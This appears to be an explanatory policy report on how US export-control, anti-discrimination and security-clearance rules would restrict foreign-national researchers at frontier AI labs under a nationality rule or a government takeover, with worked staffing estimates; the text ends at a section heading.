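# Restrictions on foreign nationals in defence-relevant AI research, and what they and a government takeover would do to staffing

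## Who counts as a foreign national and which rules apply

Frontier labs are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. Many of their researchers in the United States come from other countries. Their models can be used in weapons work, intelligence and cyber operations, and for decades the US government has limited which foreigners may handle technology with such uses. The government could apply those limits to the labs through a rule restricting access to models by nationality, or by taking over the work. How many researchers would a lab lose in either case?

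On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This made who counts as "foreign" a practical question. The word covers several groups of quite different sizes.

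### Foreign-born, foreign national, foreign person

"Foreign-born" is the broadest category. The Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) About Foreign-Born* applies it to anyone who was not a US citizen at birth, including naturalised citizens, green-card holders and students on visas. The term is also used more loosely to mean born abroad, but under the Census definition a person born in Paris to an American parent generally counts as native-born.

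In ordinary use, "foreign national" means anyone who is not a US citizen, including permanent residents (green card holders).

Export-control law uses a narrower category, "foreign persons". The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines a foreign person as an individual who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident (green-card holder) or a "protected individual", which includes refugees and people with asylum. Anyone in those three groups is a "US person". Congress wrote the same definition into the export-control statute, section 4801 of title 50, in 2018, and the State Department's rules for weapons technology use nearly the same test (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

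US officials do not use "foreign national" consistently. BIS treats it in its own rules as a synonym for "foreign person", which excludes green-card holders. The rules for companies with classified contracts include green-card holders, because they define a foreign national as anyone who is not a citizen or national of the United States (eCFR, *Acronyms and Definitions*). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) described the June order as covering all foreign nationals, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce had used the BIS definition, which leaves out green-card holders.

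In certain sections of BIS's rules, "US person" also covers anyone in the United States. A British engineer in San Francisco can therefore be a US person under those sections and a foreign person under others. The narrower definition of "US person" determines who may receive controlled technology.

Four imaginary researchers show where the categories part:

| Researcher | Foreign-born | Foreign national (ordinary use) | Foreign person (export-control law) |
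|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen with a green card | Yes | Yes | No |
| British citizen on a work visa | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canadian citizen born in China, on a work visa | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Naturalised American with a second passport | Yes | No | No |

The number of researchers a rule affects depends on how it defines a foreign national. A hypothetical lab of 1,000 researchers might have 400 Americans by birth, 250 naturalised Americans, 150 green-card holders and 200 people on work visas. Sixty percent of the staff would be foreign-born. A rule against foreign persons would cover only the 200 on work visas, while a rule requiring citizenship would also cover the green-card holders, for a total of 350.

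Company-level figures on foreign nationals are not public, according to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security. The article instead cites a figure from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That group can include naturalised citizens and Americans with foreign degrees, so the figure is not a useful measure of how many people a rule would bar.

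### Visa, export control, clearance, contract

A researcher may have to pass four gates to do a given piece of work:

- The visa controls whether a foreigner may work in the United States for a particular employer.
- Export control governs whether the employer may release particular technology or source code to that person.
- A security clearance is a government decision that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level.
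- The terms of a government contract can limit who works on whatever the government is paying for.

Passing one gate does not open the next. The British researcher's visa lets her take the job, but her employer may still need a licence before showing her some of the code. The government has tied these two gates together on paper. Since February 2011, employers petitioning for several common work visas, including the H-1B for specialist workers, have had to certify that they have checked the export rules. They must declare either that no licence is necessary or that they will withhold the controlled technology until they have one, as BIS and DDTC's *Revised Form I-129 Form Requires Petitioners Certify Compliance with Export Controls* (2011) explains. (DDTC, the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, is the State Department's counterpart to BIS.)

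Two sets of US export rules cover foreign researchers' access to technology. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the Commerce Department's rules for technology with both civilian and military uses. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are the State Department's rules for weapons and their technical data. Both can apply even when nothing leaves the country. If a lab in California shows a foreign person source code or technology that the EAR control, that is a "deemed export", which Commerce treats as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For the Canadian born in China, that country is Canada. The ITAR also count any earlier citizenship, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, so the same researcher's former Chinese citizenship could matter.

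Security clearances are essentially for US citizens, though the regulations provide for a "limited access authorization", which can give a non-citizen access to some information at the two lower levels, Confidential and Secret. Clearances are therefore the main barrier for a Chinese citizen with a green card, whom export control treats much like an American.

A citizens-only hiring policy that a lab could not lawfully adopt by its own choice can become lawful if a government contract requires it. The export rules do not have this effect. The Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) explains that neither the EAR nor the ITAR contains hiring requirements, and that companies have broken discrimination law by acting as if jobs involving controlled technology had to go to citizens. The discrimination statute,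 section 1324b of title 8, makes an exception where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires the employer to discriminate by citizenship.

The statute's ban on discrimination by citizenship status does not protect people on ordinary work visas. It also stops protecting green-card holders who do not apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. They remain US persons for export purposes, but lose the statute's protection against employers who prefer citizens.

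### What research staff do, and what they need to reach

Research staff at a frontier lab design, train and test models. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well. The weights and the model's architecture together are the entire working model, so anyone who has both can run it. Customers send prompts over the internet and get answers back without ever having access to the weights.

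Very little frontier research can be done with only a customer's access to a model. Someone improving the training process has to read and change the source code, start training runs and examine unfinished versions of the model. Someone studying how a model reaches its answers needs to record its internal activity, which normally means working with the weights. Evaluators test models before release, and some check whether a model can help a user make a biological weapon or break into a network. Just Security notes that internal models are typically more capable and less constrained than the public versions, and that a weapons evaluation could release controlled information to whoever runs it.

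The number of people a rule affects depends on what it restricts as well as whom. The article proposes stricter checks for people with more access. Most employees would need only a check of their status and of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or run weapons and cyber evaluations would get a closer review of their foreign contacts, and the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would get the strictest checks. The first group presumably includes the sales and legal departments. The share who query unreleased models must be far higher among researchers, because comparing a new version with the last one is much of their job. If a rule covered only the handling of raw weights, a lab could probably reassign the small number of people affected. A ban on any use of unreleased models would prevent most of the affected researchers from doing their work.

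### From contract conditions to a state project

"Government takeover" here means any arrangement in which the state, rather than the company, decides who may work on frontier models. Takeovers vary in how much control the state has.

A mild form of government control is a contract in which the government buys a service and sets terms for the staff who provide it. If the work involves classified information, those staff need clearances, but other staff are unaffected. This is hardly a takeover unless the contract grows to cover the lab's main models. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, is close to this approach. It directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models. Just Security reports that the possible assistance it listed included help with vetting personnel. Companies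 can presumably decline to take part.

Legal compulsion goes further: the company stays private and keeps its managers, but officials decide who may have access to the product. The Commerce Department can do this without a general rule by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for a named item. A separate Just Security article says Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. Compulsion could also cover the whole industry. The Information reported that administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models, but dropped the idea from a June executive order after the companies objected.

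Under the fullest form of government control, the state owns the lab or directs it so closely that ownership hardly matters. Staff become government employees or cleared contractors. If the government classifies the core work, everyone doing it needs a clearance, which excludes the green-card holders whom an export rule would have allowed. In the invented lab, moving from an export rule to a clearance rule raises the number of people barred from 200 to at least 350, not counting citizens who fail the background check. The government need not classify everything, and it could make exceptions for people it badly wanted. How far it would do so is hard to predict.

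### Exclusion and departure

A lab can lose researchers through exclusion, when a rule bars them from the work, or through departure, when they choose to leave. Public debate often conflates the two, although they work differently.

Exclusion depends on a person's immigration status, so a lab with a staff list and everyone's status could work out in an afternoon how many people would be excluded. Exclusion can also be partial or temporary. An excluded researcher may stay on the payroll, move to uncontrolled work and return once a licence is granted.

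Departure is voluntary, so US citizens may leave too. Export rules do not exclude the naturalised American, but she might resign because she does not want to build weapons, or because half her team has gone. Departure also includes people who turn down a job offer, although they do not appear in resignation counts. Just Security expects losses of this kind if prospective researchers come to believe the government will restrict their work.

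If the invented lab comes under a citizenship rule and a tenth of the remaining 650 researchers then quit, it loses 415 people. The rule excludes 350 of them, and the other 65 are a guess about how many would quit. A licence or an exemption can bring back an excluded researcher, but probably not someone who left on principle.

### The available evidence

Counts of researchers usually record where people were born or studied, and seldom their current immigration status. The June 2026 order is the only direct trial of a nationality rule at a frontier lab, but Commerce lifted it after 18 days, too soon to show who would have left. The argument for restrictions rests mainly on espionage cases, which include only the spies whom investigators caught and so give no rate for foreign staff as a whole. Studies of earlier restrictions on foreign scientists can measure real changes in behaviour, but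 in other fields and under rules that may have been milder or harsher than a ban on model access. The history of weapons programmes shows what governments did when they needed foreign-born talent, but the cases are few, and war gave scientists reasons to join that an AI project might lack. Lab employees have signed letters and sometimes resigned over government work, but signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job. Plans for a state-run project, which estimate who would stay, address the question most directly but rest mostly on assumptions.

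## What export-control law says about employing foreign researchers

Export rules don't stop a frontier lab from hiring a foreign researcher, but the lab may need a licence before showing that person some of its technology or source code. Whether it needs one depends on the item, the person and the person's country.

### A deemed export, step by step

Suppose a lab in San Francisco keeps a tool for breaking into computer networks, which it uses to test how well its models can hack. A British engineer on a work visa asks a colleague for the source code. The colleague should work through five questions before sending it.

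BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, makes all items in the United States "subject to the EAR" unless an exclusion applies, but this alone places no obligation on the lab. Licence requirements mostly come from the Commerce Control List, which describes items by technical specification and gives each class a code. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labelled EAR99, and a lab can usually share them freely. However, the Stockholm peace-research institute SIPRI points out that controls may also apply to unlisted items because of who will use them or what they will be used for. This example assumes that the hacking tool is on the list.

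Under section 734.15, technology or source code is "released" when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals it, or learns it through a spoken or written exchange. Reading code over a colleague's shoulder counts, and so does hearing it explained at a whiteboard. Running the finished program may not, because the deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, the compiled form that a machine executes. On this wording, permission to open a file is not a release until the person opens it. A colleague who hands over a password knowing that it will lead to an unauthorised release needs the same authorisation as they would to send the code itself.

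Is the recipient a foreign person? The British engineer is, because she has no US citizenship, green card or protected status.

To which country does the release count? For her it is the United Kingdom, her only country of citizenship or permanent residency.

Whether an employer needs a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign researcher depends on the technology, the researcher's nationality and whether an exception applies. Just Security notes that existing exceptions let companies release certain controlled technology to nationals of partner countries, but that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. A British engineer may well get access to controlled code the same day, while a Chinese colleague with the same job and type of visa would probably have to wait for a licence.

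### Which country a researcher belongs to

Under the EAR, only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts, so a Chinese citizen who became a permanent resident of Canada before moving to California on a work visa is treated as Canadian. The rule can also disadvantage people, since a Canadian who later became a permanent resident of China would be treated as Chinese.

The ITAR test is wider: section 120.50(b), as reproduced by CustomsMobile, counts every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. The four researchers from the opening section come out as follows, if the British citizen has never had another nationality or residency and the Canadian was once a Chinese citizen:

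| Researcher | Country under the EAR | Countries under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen with a green card | None (US person) | None (US person) |
| British citizen on a work visa | United Kingdom | United Kingdom |
| Canadian citizen born in China, on a work visa | Canada | Canada and China |
| Naturalised American with a second passport | None (US person) | None (US person) |

Only the Canadian's position changes, but it changes a lot. Just Security reports that the State Department has a policy of denying ITAR licences for Chinese nationals. That policy should apply to her too, because the ITAR treat releasing data to her as an export to China. They do so even though she lost her Chinese citizenship under Chinese law when she settled abroad and became Canadian. The Chinese citizen with a green card, however, can see the same data without a licence.

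Compliance offices differ in how they read the ITAR test. The University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* guidance says the State Department considers country of birth as well as current citizenships. On that reading, someone born in Shanghai to British parents would count as Chinese without ever having held a Chinese passport. The regulation mentions citizenship and residency, not birth, so a lab that followed Pittsburgh's guidance might exclude a few people whom the regulation does not.

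Section 126.18 of ITAR is much less strict about nationality. Its starting principle is that nationality alone does not bar access to defence articles, including technical data. An employer can rely on a clearance from its host government, or screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. According to Just Security, this screening covers regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other signs that the person might pass technology on.

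Section 126.18 applies to foreign organisations that already have approval to hold the material, and covers their own dual-national and third-country employees, so a lab in California cannot use it. The EAR have a similar provision for employers outside the United States, in section 734.20. A London company with authorised access to controlled technology can release it to a Chinese employee if it screens her contacts, gets a non-disclosure agreement, keeps records and meets the section's other conditions. If she took a job in San Francisco, her new employer would need a licence to release the same technology to her. It is hard to see why she would be a greater risk there. The two agencies already accept screening employees by conduct as a substitute for excluding them by nationality, at least abroad.

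### Published work, code and training data

Most of what AI researchers read is outside the rules, because the EAR do not apply to published technology and software. Publication includes posting something on a public website or presenting it at an open conference. It also covers sending a manuscript to foreign co-authors or reviewers, if the writer means it to become public on acceptance. (Some encryption software is an exception.)

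Results of "fundamental research" are exempt too, even before they are published. To qualify, the work must be of a kind that scientists ordinarily publish and share, and the researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. University groups often meet this test, but frontier labs often don't because they keep their best training methods secret. Once a company decides to keep a result proprietary, the exemption ends and the result becomes subject to the EAR. Even then, it needs a licence only if it falls under a listed category or some other control.

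A government takeover would narrow this exemption further. Under section 734.8, government-funded research that is subject to specific security controls, such as a ban on non-citizens taking part, qualifies only after the researchers have satisfied the controls and are free to publish. A state project that kept its results secret would therefore lose the exemption entirely.

Ordinary training code mostly gets no special treatment under the Commerce Control List. Data can be a bigger problem when a lab works for the military. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* warns that a training set may itself be ITAR technical data if it contains performance specifications of listed weapons, targeting parameters or output from simulations of controlled missions. This depends on the information in the file, not its format. A foreign engineer who joins a debugging session on such a project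 could receive a deemed export even if nobody sends a document.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Model weights had no category of their own on the control list until January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created classification 4E091 for the weights of certain advanced models. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes these as the first export controls on AI models.

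The classification covered models trained with 10^26 or more operations, counting the initial training and any later training. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many, and 100,000 such chips running at full speed would take under twelve days. According to *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, BIS used the number of operations as a rough proxy for how capable a model was.

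The rule excluded published weights and any closed model trained with less computation than the most advanced published one. The threshold could therefore rise without Commerce doing anything. If a company had published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer would no longer have been controlled.

Exporting 4E091 weights to any country required a licence. Commerce's default was to approve applications for 18 allied jurisdictions, including Britain, Canada, Japan and Taiwan, and to refuse all others, including several NATO members, Israel and Singapore as well as China.

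Applying this to lab staff would have been very disruptive, but the rule included an exemption that avoided the problem. ArentFox Schiff explains that deemed exports needed no licence if they went to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or one of the allied jurisdictions. The exemption applied regardless of the employee's nationality, so a Chinese citizen employed permanently by a US lab could have gone on handling the weights. It did not clearly cover contractors and visiting researchers, who may have been at greater risk of losing access.

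The rule had an odd afterlife:

- In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.
- On February 26, 2026, BIS sent a final rule that was to rescind parts of the framework to the White House for review. It withdrew the draft on March 13, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) recorded.
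- In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) concluded that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.
- On November 19, 2026, Commerce formally rescinded it, in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

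The November rule deals mainly with chips and overseas data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) notes that the rule also removed classification 4E091. The law firm lists what survived from the Diffusion Rule, including a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of a rule on foreign-made advanced chips. Neither concerns researchers' access to weights. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so details may change.

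As of December 2026, no entry on the control list is written specifically for the weights of frontier models. A lab does not ordinarily need a licence to let a foreign researcher work with these weights, unless the weights fall under another control. Commerce can still impose a licence requirement on a single company by is-informed letter, as it did with Anthropic in June. That letter covered the employees whom the Diffusion Rule would have exempted.

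Giving someone a model's weights also differs from letting them use the model. BIS has historically held that letting foreigners use software on a US server is not an export if they cannot download it or receive its code, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), though the June order put in dispute whether that view applies to AI models.

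### When a model's answer is controlled

Khawam and Schnabel argue in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that a model's answers might need a licence even if its weights and code do not. The ITAR define technical data by what the information is for, such as designing or producing a weapon, and the EAR define technology similarly. Neither definition depends on whether an engineer or a machine wrote the information, so a usable design for a missile guidance system would be controlled in a chat window as well as on paper.

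The Law Reform Institute tested whether public models could produce technical data controlled under ITAR. It worked with a specialist who had classified items for the State Department, and asked models from four leading US developers about several categories of weapons. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category. The testers didn't try to get around the models' safeguards, so a determined user could probably have got more.

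The tests were a proof of concept. Nobody built the items to see whether the designs worked, and the institute has reasonably not disclosed which categories it tried, because doing so would help people evade the rules. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check the results or tell how often an ordinary research session would produce controlled material. However, the article dates from late 2025, and models have become much more capable since.

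Published information is exempt, and models learn largely from public text, so Khawam and Schnabel accept that many answers will qualify for the exemption. But a model can combine scattered facts into guidance found in no single source, or extrapolate beyond them, and an answer to one user is not a publication. The ITAR's exemption is also narrower than the EAR's, so information that qualifies under the EAR may not qualify under the ITAR. This reading of the rules seems right, although it leaves a lot of uncertainty about particular answers. Lawfare is a little more cautious, writing that the EAR's definition of technology "arguably" covers model outputs. When Khawam and Schnabel wrote, neither agency had issued authoritative guidance.

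The problem is more serious for lab employees than for customers, because employees work with less restricted internal versions of the models. An employee could even cause a violation alone, since section 734.15 requires authorisation for any act that causes a release of controlled technology "to yourself". A foreign researcher who prompts a model into describing a controlled process may therefore need a licence to read the reply. However, a lab knows who its employees are, while a public service has to guess its users' nationality.

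A lab cannot know whether a model's next answer will fall under the EAR, the ITAR or neither. An expert can take hours to decide this for a single document. If the answer falls under the ITAR, applying for a licence to share it with a Chinese national is unlikely to help, because US policy is to deny such licences. Just Security expects labs to keep Chinese nationals off work designed to draw out weapons information, such as some biological and nuclear evaluations, but to leave their general access to models unchanged. Under the ITAR's nationality test, labs would also have to keep a Canadian born in China off that work.

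### Licences and technology control plans

A lab that needs a deemed-export licence has to apply separately for each foreign person. The application includes the researcher's résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. They can attach conditions to an approval, such as limits on access and procedures for monitoring it. The researcher may not do the controlled work until the licence arrives.

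Section 750.4 of the EAR gives the agencies 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the President, though some steps, such as pre-licence checks, don't count towards the limit. Three months is a long time to keep someone off a project at a frontier lab, but the employee can do other work in the meantime, so the loss depends on how much of the job involves controlled material.

Companies keep that share small with a technology control plan, which sets out who may access controlled technology and how the company screens people and logs their access. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have used these plans for decades. In its guidance, BIS looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. A plan can involve a locked room, a restricted code repository, a list of people with access to each, and periodic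 checks that the list is accurate.

An AI lab would have to keep different logs from an aerospace company, which only needs to record who opened which drawing because the drawings already exist. A model can generate controlled information that nobody has stored, so Just Security recommends that labs log employees' questions to their internal models and the models' answers. Such logs would discourage misuse and give the lab records to show the government if it had to report a violation. They would also record a great deal about how researchers work, which some will presumably dislike.

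State law can limit how labs screen personnel. Most frontier labs are headquartered in California, where an employer that commissions an investigative report on someone must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get the person's written permission and let them request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not be shared with the candidate. Just Security suggests that federal agencies could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation.

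The ordinary rules, applied item by item, would exclude far fewer people than an order covering every foreign person's access to a model. In the hypothetical lab of 1,000 researchers, 200 are on work visas. Suppose 20 of those 200 run hacking or weapons evaluations, and eight of them are Chinese. The lab might move the eight to other projects, apply for a few licences for the remaining twelve and change nothing for the other 180. The numbers would be different at a lab with many military contracts.

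### Anti-discrimination law

If the lab hires only citizens to avoid the export-control rules, it risks violating the discrimination statute, section 1324b, as several employers have found.

The law firm Clifford Chance agreed in 2018 to pay $132,000 after it kept non-citizens and dual citizens off a document-review project that involved ITAR data. Such a policy excludes naturalised Americans who hold a second passport, although they are US persons under both sets of rules. Honda Aircraft paid $44,626 in 2019 over job postings that restricted applicants by citizenship status. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 after it required green-card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work. It had combined its export checks with the form that every US employer uses to verify permission to work.

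A lab can avoid General Motors' mistake by keeping the two checks separate and asking about export status only to decide what a new employee may access.

The statute's ban on citizenship discrimination does not protect people on work visas, but they can still complain of national-origin discrimination under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, for instance if a lab hires British visa holders and turns away equally qualified Chinese ones. Title VII has an exception for jobs with security requirements under a statute or executive order, but it is unclear how far a lab could rely on it for export-controlled work.

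The penalties also push employers towards excluding too many people. A company that cared only about fines would turn away a borderline candidate. *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* (Upadhyay, 2026), a client alert for the law firm Buchalter, puts civil fines at upwards of $374,000 per violation under the EAR and $1.2 million under the ITAR, with up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. Boeing paid $51 million to settle a case that covered unauthorised transfers of defence data to foreign persons and other violations. That was about 140 times what General Motors paid for excluding people unlawfully.

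Enforcement of the discrimination statute also varies with the administration. In August 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that the company had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs and wrongly cited export law as the reason. The department dropped the case in early 2025.

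## What security-clearance law says about who may do classified AI work

A lab may lawfully turn away non-citizens when a job requires a security clearance, because an executive order reserves clearances for US citizens. Most work at a private frontier lab requires no clearance, whatever its military value. That would change if the government bought the work or took it over.

### What the government can classify

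A company cannot classify its own research. Under the current classification order, Executive Order 13526, only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials with delegated authority can classify information, according to the text in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*. They can classify only information that the government owns, controls, produces or has others produce for it, a condition kept from the White House's 1995 order. A training method that OpenAI developed with its own money doesn't meet that condition, so nobody needs a clearance to read it, though OpenAI can treat it as a trade secret and export law may restrict which foreigners see it.

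The 1995 order defined "control" as an agency's authority to regulate access to information it originated. Under that definition, the June order against Anthropic presumably did not make its models government information, because Commerce had not originated them.

A classified contract affects only the staff who work on it. In a takeover, everything the project produced would be government information, so officials could classify all of it. The number of people excluded would depend largely on how much they classified. Sella Nevo, the lead author of a RAND report on protecting model weights, argued in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most lab work does not require direct access to the full frontier model's weights, so the strictest security need apply only to small groups. This seems right for a lot of engineering, but it is less convincing for research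 on how the newest model behaves, unless a smaller model can stand in for it.

Nuclear weapons information has its own legal category, "Restricted Data", which Congress created in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept in the 1954 Act that is still in force. It covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of the material in them. Lawyers call it "born secret" because it counts as classified from the moment it exists, without any official deciding so. The government has argued that this applies even to private work, so a lab that tests whether its model can help design a nuclear weapon might create classified information without having a government contract. The courts have never settled whether the government can enforce this. In 1979 it obtained a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar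 material appeared elsewhere.

### Citizens only, with a narrow exception

The citizenship requirement comes from the White House's *Executive Order 12968* (1995), which makes only US citizens eligible for a clearance and so excludes green-card holders. An investigation must also find positive evidence of the applicant's loyalty, honesty and sound judgment, and officials must resolve any doubt against the applicant. Clearance holders may see only the classified information they need for their work.

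The exception is the Limited Access Authorization. The industrial security rule, in the eCFR, restricts it in several ways:

- The person must have "unique or unusual skills or expertise" that a specific government contract urgently needs.
- No citizen who has a clearance, or could get one, is readily available.
- The government must have decided that it can release the information to the person's country of citizenship.
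- The authorization never covers Top Secret information, Restricted Data, intelligence or communications security.

The White House order also requires that investigators be able to check the previous ten years of the person's life. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles most background investigations, describes the procedure in *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*. The authorization is not a clearance. It covers one programme and ends when that programme does. The employer needs an approved technology control plan. The applicant goes through the type of investigation used for Top Secret, although the authorization allows access only up to Secret. The industrial security rule allows these authorizations only in "rare circumstances" but doesn't give a number.

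The condition about the person's country probably matters most. The United States shares many secrets with Britain, so a British researcher with unusual skills has a plausible case. It is hard to think of classified AI work that the United States would release to China, so the exception is almost no use to a Chinese citizen, with or without a green card. The ten-year check is another obstacle. If a Chinese researcher moved to California four years ago, investigators would have to look into six years of her life in China.

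Only current citizenship counts under the order, so the Canadian born in China is treated as Canadian. But before applying, her employer must obtain either a disclosure decision from a government official or an export licence from the State Department. The licence falls under the ITAR, which count her former Chinese citizenship, so the employer would be wise to seek the disclosure decision.

The executive branch can relax these limits. An agency head can make exceptions to the order's conditions for non-citizens where "substantial national security interests" justify it. The citizenship requirement is in an executive order, so a President could amend it without Congress. A government that took over a lab would therefore have legal ways to keep its foreign researchers, at least outside nuclear work.

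### Family abroad and second passports

Naturalised Americans are eligible for clearances on the same terms as Americans by birth, but some face harder questions. Officials decide each case under thirteen guidelines in the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD 4. Under several of these, debts, heavy drinking or illegal drug use can count against any applicant, so a clearance rule would also exclude some Americans by birth. Two others apply mainly to people with foreign ties.

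Under Guideline B, which covers foreign influence, contact with a relative abroad can disqualify someone if it creates a heightened risk of pressure or manipulation. Property or business interests abroad, or a housemate, can raise the same concern. Officials consider which country is involved, particularly whether it has a reputation for trying to get secrets from Americans. An applicant can answer the concern by showing that the relationship is unlikely to force a choice between the two countries, or that their loyalties in the United States are deep and longstanding. They can also show that the contact is casual and infrequent, but few people have so little contact with their parents.

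Suppose two naturalised American engineers do the same job and call their parents every week, but one's parents live in Toronto and the other's in Hangzhou. The engineer with parents in Hangzhou will have a harder time getting a clearance, even if she has lived in California longer and gave up her Chinese citizenship years ago. The executive order forbids discrimination by national origin in granting access, but where someone's relatives live is closely related to where that person was born. The security argument for the guideline is that a foreign government can put pressure on even a loyal person by threatening their family.

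Guideline C concerns foreign preference, meaning conduct that suggests a person favours another country over the United States. Holding a second citizenship or exercising its rights is not disqualifying by itself. Hiding a foreign passport, failing to use a US passport when entering or leaving the United States, taking a post in a foreign government, or applying for another citizenship can raise a concern. If someone has a second nationality only through birth or parentage and shows no other sign of foreign preference, that counts in their favour.

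This is much more lenient than the old rule. Until June 2017, a naturalised American who exercised any right of citizenship of any foreign country faced disqualification, and could overcome this only by being willing to renounce that citizenship and surrender the passport, according to ClearanceJobs (2017), a site for cleared workers. The Defense Department has since stopped routinely requiring dual citizens to hand over or destroy their foreign passports, according to DCSA guidance (2019).

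For the four researchers from the opening section, clearance law and export-control law give quite different results:

| Researcher | Export-control law | Security clearance | Limited Access Authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen with a green card | No licence needed | Not eligible | Almost certainly useless |
| British citizen on a work visa | May need a licence | Not eligible | Possible, up to Secret |
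| Canadian citizen born in China, on a work visa | May need a licence; ITAR licence likely refused | Not eligible | Possible, but former citizenship may complicate it |
| Naturalised American with a second passport | No licence needed | Eligible, with scrutiny of foreign ties | Not needed |

Under clearance law, the green-card holder may end up with less access than the British visa holder, which reverses their positions under export law.

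It is harder to estimate how many citizens would fail. In March 2026, the director of the Defense Department's hearings office told NISPPAC, a committee where officials and contractors discuss industrial security, that 98 percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably (NISPPAC 2026, minutes). At that rate, 13 of the 650 citizens in the hypothetical lab of 1,000 would fail. But the 98 percent includes people who already held clearances, and employers have little reason to put forward applicants who look likely to be refused. A takeover would put a whole workforce through the process at once, including people with close family in China who had never considered applying. If 10 percent of the 250 naturalised Americans and 2 percent of the other 400 citizens failed, the total would be 33. The 10 percent is invented, and the true rate could be much higher or lower.

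### How long a clearance takes

Officials gave the latest figures for defence contractors at a 2026 meeting of the same committee, and ClearanceJobs reported them, in days:

| Level | Starting the case | Investigation | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 | 59 | 117 | 197 |
| Top Secret | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 |

The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives much lower averages of 44 days for Secret and 57 for Top Secret, the fastest in over a decade. Those averages cover only the investigation, and only the fastest 90 percent of cases. Clearing the backlog of investigations shifted the delay to the decision stage, where 3,000 cases at the Top Secret tier and 9,000 at the Secret tier were waiting by March, according to the NISPPAC minutes.

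All of these figures are approximate. GAO reported in December 2025 that the statistics used to oversee the clearance process contained inaccurate or incomplete data. *What DCSA Actually Does*, a post on a job board's blog, says that 86 percent of agencies' timeliness data was inaccurate, and that a third of the inaccurate data was off by more than 20 percent. It is still fairly clear that clearances are slow, because GAO also found that agencies missed their time goals for nearly every phase and that initial Top Secret clearances became slower between fiscal years 2022 and 2025.

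A citizen can sometimes start classified work without waiting eight months. The government can grant temporary eligibility, often called an interim clearance, while the investigation continues, if nothing adverse has turned up. It normally lasts no more than a year. Officials can withdraw it without a right of appeal, and an interim Secret clearance does not give access to Restricted Data. The eCFR rule excludes non-citizens from temporary access. Naturalised citizens can get it, though foreign relatives alone might delay it.

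A lab cannot prepare for a takeover by clearing its staff in advance. Contractors may request clearances only for the minimum number of people their classified work requires, and the rule forbids using requests to build "a cache of cleared employees". Most of the wait for clearances would therefore start when the classified work did, unless the government changed the rule or awarded contracts early.

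### Clearing the company

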